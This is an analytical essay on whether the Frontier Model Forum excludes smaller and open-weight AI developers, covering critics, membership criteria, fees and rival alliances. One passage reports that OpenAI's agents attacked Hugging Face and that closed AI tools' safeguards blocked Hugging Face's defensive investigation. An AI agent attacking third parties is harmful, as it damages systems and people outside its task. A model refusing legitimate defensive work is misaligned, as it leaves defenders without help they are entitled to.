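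Jaeger Glucina, managing director of the legal AI company Luminance, made a more serious accusation in *Why big tech shouldn't dictate AI regulation*. Glucina argued that rules that followed only big tech's lead would harm competition, and suggested that this was "the aim of initiatives like the Frontier Model Forum". The article offers no evidence about the founders' motives, and its examples of burdens on smaller firms are the EU's AI Act and data protection law, which the Forum did not write. Luminance also has a commercial interest in the specialised models that Glucina wanted regulators to make room for.

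Others worried about regulatory capture, in which companies steer rules to their own advantage. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, interviewed Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who has written a book on lobbying. Fagan expected policymakers to depend on AI companies, because outsiders will always know less about how a model was built. But he thought policymakers, not the Forum, should prevent undue influence. PYMNTS's *Big Tech’s ‘Frontier Model Forum’ Tackles ‘Responsible AI’* relayed remarks from the Financial Times by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who wanted government to regulate the companies from outside.

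The Forum says it does not lobby. Its tax return for the year to June 2024, which Siviq republished, supports this in a narrow sense, because the Forum ticked a box stating that it had spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying, all of it in-house. But Fagan counted any attempt to influence policymaking as lobbying, and by that standard the Forum does some. Early on, it hoped to "feed into" work on AI by the G7, the OECD and a US-EU council. If a government turned one of the Forum's issue briefs into an official standard, the member firms would in effect have written the first draft. These critics were writing around the time of the Forum's launch, so none of them could point to a rule it had shaped in ways that disadvantaged smaller firms.

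ITPro also quoted two experts who had doubts for reasons other than exclusion. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, saw practically no chance that "diehard competitors" would agree on a useful solution and get it adopted for closed and open models everywhere. Kate Devlin of King's College London welcomed the Forum in principle but found its announcement too focused on technical approaches.

More recent warnings about large AI firms are often not about the Forum. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions in private meetings, without political accountability. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, similarly complained that a few private firms are writing the rules without input from citizens. Admitting more companies to the Forum would not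 answer either complaint, because the new members would also be AI companies.

### Small developers and the capability criterion

A membership test based on capability excludes most small developers by design. The Forum justifies this by its focus on severe risks, which tend to appear first in the most capable models. The companies training those models therefore have the most to tell one another. A start-up that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model would have little to add.

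This is a good reason to have some threshold. The threshold also doesn't rule out every small company, because it is based on capability rather than headcount. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees when it co-founded the Forum, though it had raised more than $1 billion.

But the twelve-month definition doesn't fully fit the Forum's reasoning, because it compares a model with other models, whereas the danger depends on what the model can do. Suppose a leading model can guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack, and eighteen months later a small developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Defences may have improved by then, but the model could still do a lot of harm. Its developer would probably fail the membership test because the leading models would have become more capable. Such a developer may also have the fewest safety staff and the most to learn from the Forum.

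The definition covers only general-purpose models, so it also leaves out developers of specialised ones, including biological models that help design proteins. Universities and small companies develop many of these biological models. Glucina argued that specialised models could be put to sensitive uses sooner and more safely. That may be true in law, but some biological models could contribute to the risks that the Forum works on.

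Letting companies qualify by deploying models at scale, which may have helped Amazon, favours large companies more directly. Big distributors can watch for misuse across many customers, which is a safety reason to include them, but that reason has little to do with who builds the most capable models.

All of this assumes severe risks are the right focus. Bender thought fears of machines taking over distracted people from data theft, surveillance and insecure gig work. Much weaker models can contribute to those harms, so a body that addressed such harms would have no reason to admit only frontier developers. The Forum can reasonably choose a narrower subject, but that weakens its claim to speak for the whole AI industry.

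### The cost of membership

Membership fees are the second possible barrier, and the Forum's accounts allow a rough estimate of them. The tax return records $2 million in "membership dues" for the 2024 financial year and only about $1,100 in other income. At the end of that year the Forum was still owed $500,000, a quarter of the total, which would be consistent with one of the four founders not having paid yet. Equal shares of the Forum's 2025 revenue would come to $500,000 a year for each of the six members, or $1.5 million each over the three-year commitment. This is only an illustration, because the Forum has not published its actual fees.

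$1.5 million is trivial for the richest developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The sum would matter more to a company with a small budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million, so three years of fees at this rate would come to more than a quarter of that. A university laboratory or a small non-profit could hardly afford the fees, but it would usually fail the capability test anyway. The fees therefore probably exclude few developers that would otherwise qualify, though they could put some off.

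A small applicant would also have to pay for the work behind its safety documents: writing guidelines, running reviews and supporting outside research. A company with thousands of employees can spread these costs more easily than one with fifty.

The Forum could probably have afforded a discount for one or two small companies. It spent $1.03 million in its first financial year and finished with $974,676 in net assets, partly because it was still starting up. Its executive director arrived in October 2023 and the first employee under him in March 2024. The Forum doesn't advertise a discount, although an applicant may be able to negotiate one.

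### Open-weight developers

The claim that the Forum shut out open developers is the weakest of the three. No membership criterion forbids a company to release its model weights, and the Forum admitted Meta, then the most prominent open-weight developer in the United States, about a month after Meta released Llama 3. If the Forum had wanted to keep such companies out, it would have started with Meta.

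Some other members have also released open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and, in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Google and OpenAI did not initially sign the July 2026 industry letter supporting open-weight AI, but they added their names within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic had not signed.

Some of the Forum's work is less useful to a member that publishes its model weights. If Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak through the information-sharing agreement, it can change the safeguards on the service it runs. A company that has published its weights can fix the next version, but it cannot recall or repair the copies people have already downloaded. Its safety reviews therefore have to catch most problems before release, though an open-weight developer can hold such reviews as well as any other developer.

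Meta has become less open since it joined. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward", and the company released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model. A year later he cited safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without the weights, though it hoped to open later versions. There is no sign that the Forum influenced the change, but Meta's admission is now weaker evidence that the Forum includes open-weight developers.

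No other developer known mainly for open models has joined. Mistral and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, which is enough to explain their absence. xAI could become a better test of whether the criteria shut out open developers, because it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

### The AI Alliance and the Open Secure AI Alliance

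Companies outside the Forum have formed larger groups. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, a little over four months after the Forum's announcement, with more than 50 founding members. They included the chipmakers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the image-model developer Stability AI, and public bodies and universities such as NASA, CERN and Yale. The Alliance promotes open AI development through shared benchmarks, safety tools, open models and education, and argues for open models in policy debates.

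Meta was the only one of the Forum's six members that helped found the Alliance. It joined the Forum less than six months later, so it evidently did not see the two as alternatives. Many of the Alliance's other founders, such as universities and research agencies, had no frontier model and no reason to apply to the Forum.

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 with a narrower purpose, to build and share open tools for finding and fixing security flaws in software and AI agents. The immediate background was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that month. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, the tools' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

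The new alliance grew from about 30 companies to more than 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). NVIDIA's list of members includes small open-model developers such as EleutherAI and Nous Research alongside banks, telecoms companies and security firms. It also includes seven of the ten non-Forum companies that signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024: Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral, Naver, Samsung Electronics and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI).

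Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the Forum and the NVIDIA-led Open Secure AI Alliance. OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic are Forum members but are absent from the alliance (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Meta, another Forum member, is not on NVIDIA's list either.

On the whole, the two alliances are better evidence of different aims than of the Forum excluding companies. Most of the alliance's members sell software or services and don't develop frontier models, so they would not qualify for the Forum and may never have considered joining it. The two memberships also overlap, so a company can belong to both.

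There is still some rivalry between the alliance and the Forum. In the alliance's founding announcement, Nvidia warned policymakers that blanket restrictions on open frontier models could concentrate power "in a few closed providers". Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it sells chips to companies that run open models. The alliance also cannot replace the Forum's information-sharing agreement, because open tools cannot give xAI or Mistral the confidential findings that Forum members exchange.

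### The planned Standards Authority

The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could affect outsiders more than the Forum has. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, based on unnamed sources, described a plan to proceed without government oversight.

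As Stan explained, the model is FINRA, the private organization that supervises US brokerage firms. The comparison is inexact. Most US brokers have to join FINRA, which can fine them and answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three companies have not settled what powers their authority would have.

According to 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and decide which models need assessment. The planners did not expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but could include them later if their models reached the threshold. They had not decided who could become a member.

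Exemption from the first assessments would spare those developers some work, but their say in the standards is the greater concern. Some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry that would make it hard for competitors, especially open-source developers, to help set the standards. A company outside the Forum can ignore the Forum's briefs without much consequence, but if large customers or the US government began to require the new authority's approval, a developer would have to meet standards it might have had no part in setting.

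Some of the absences may be voluntary. According to the same account, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed an earlier White House plan for a regulator run jointly by government and industry. That plan stalled, and the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. It is unclear whether Meta, Nvidia or smaller developers would want to join the authority, or whether the three companies would let them.
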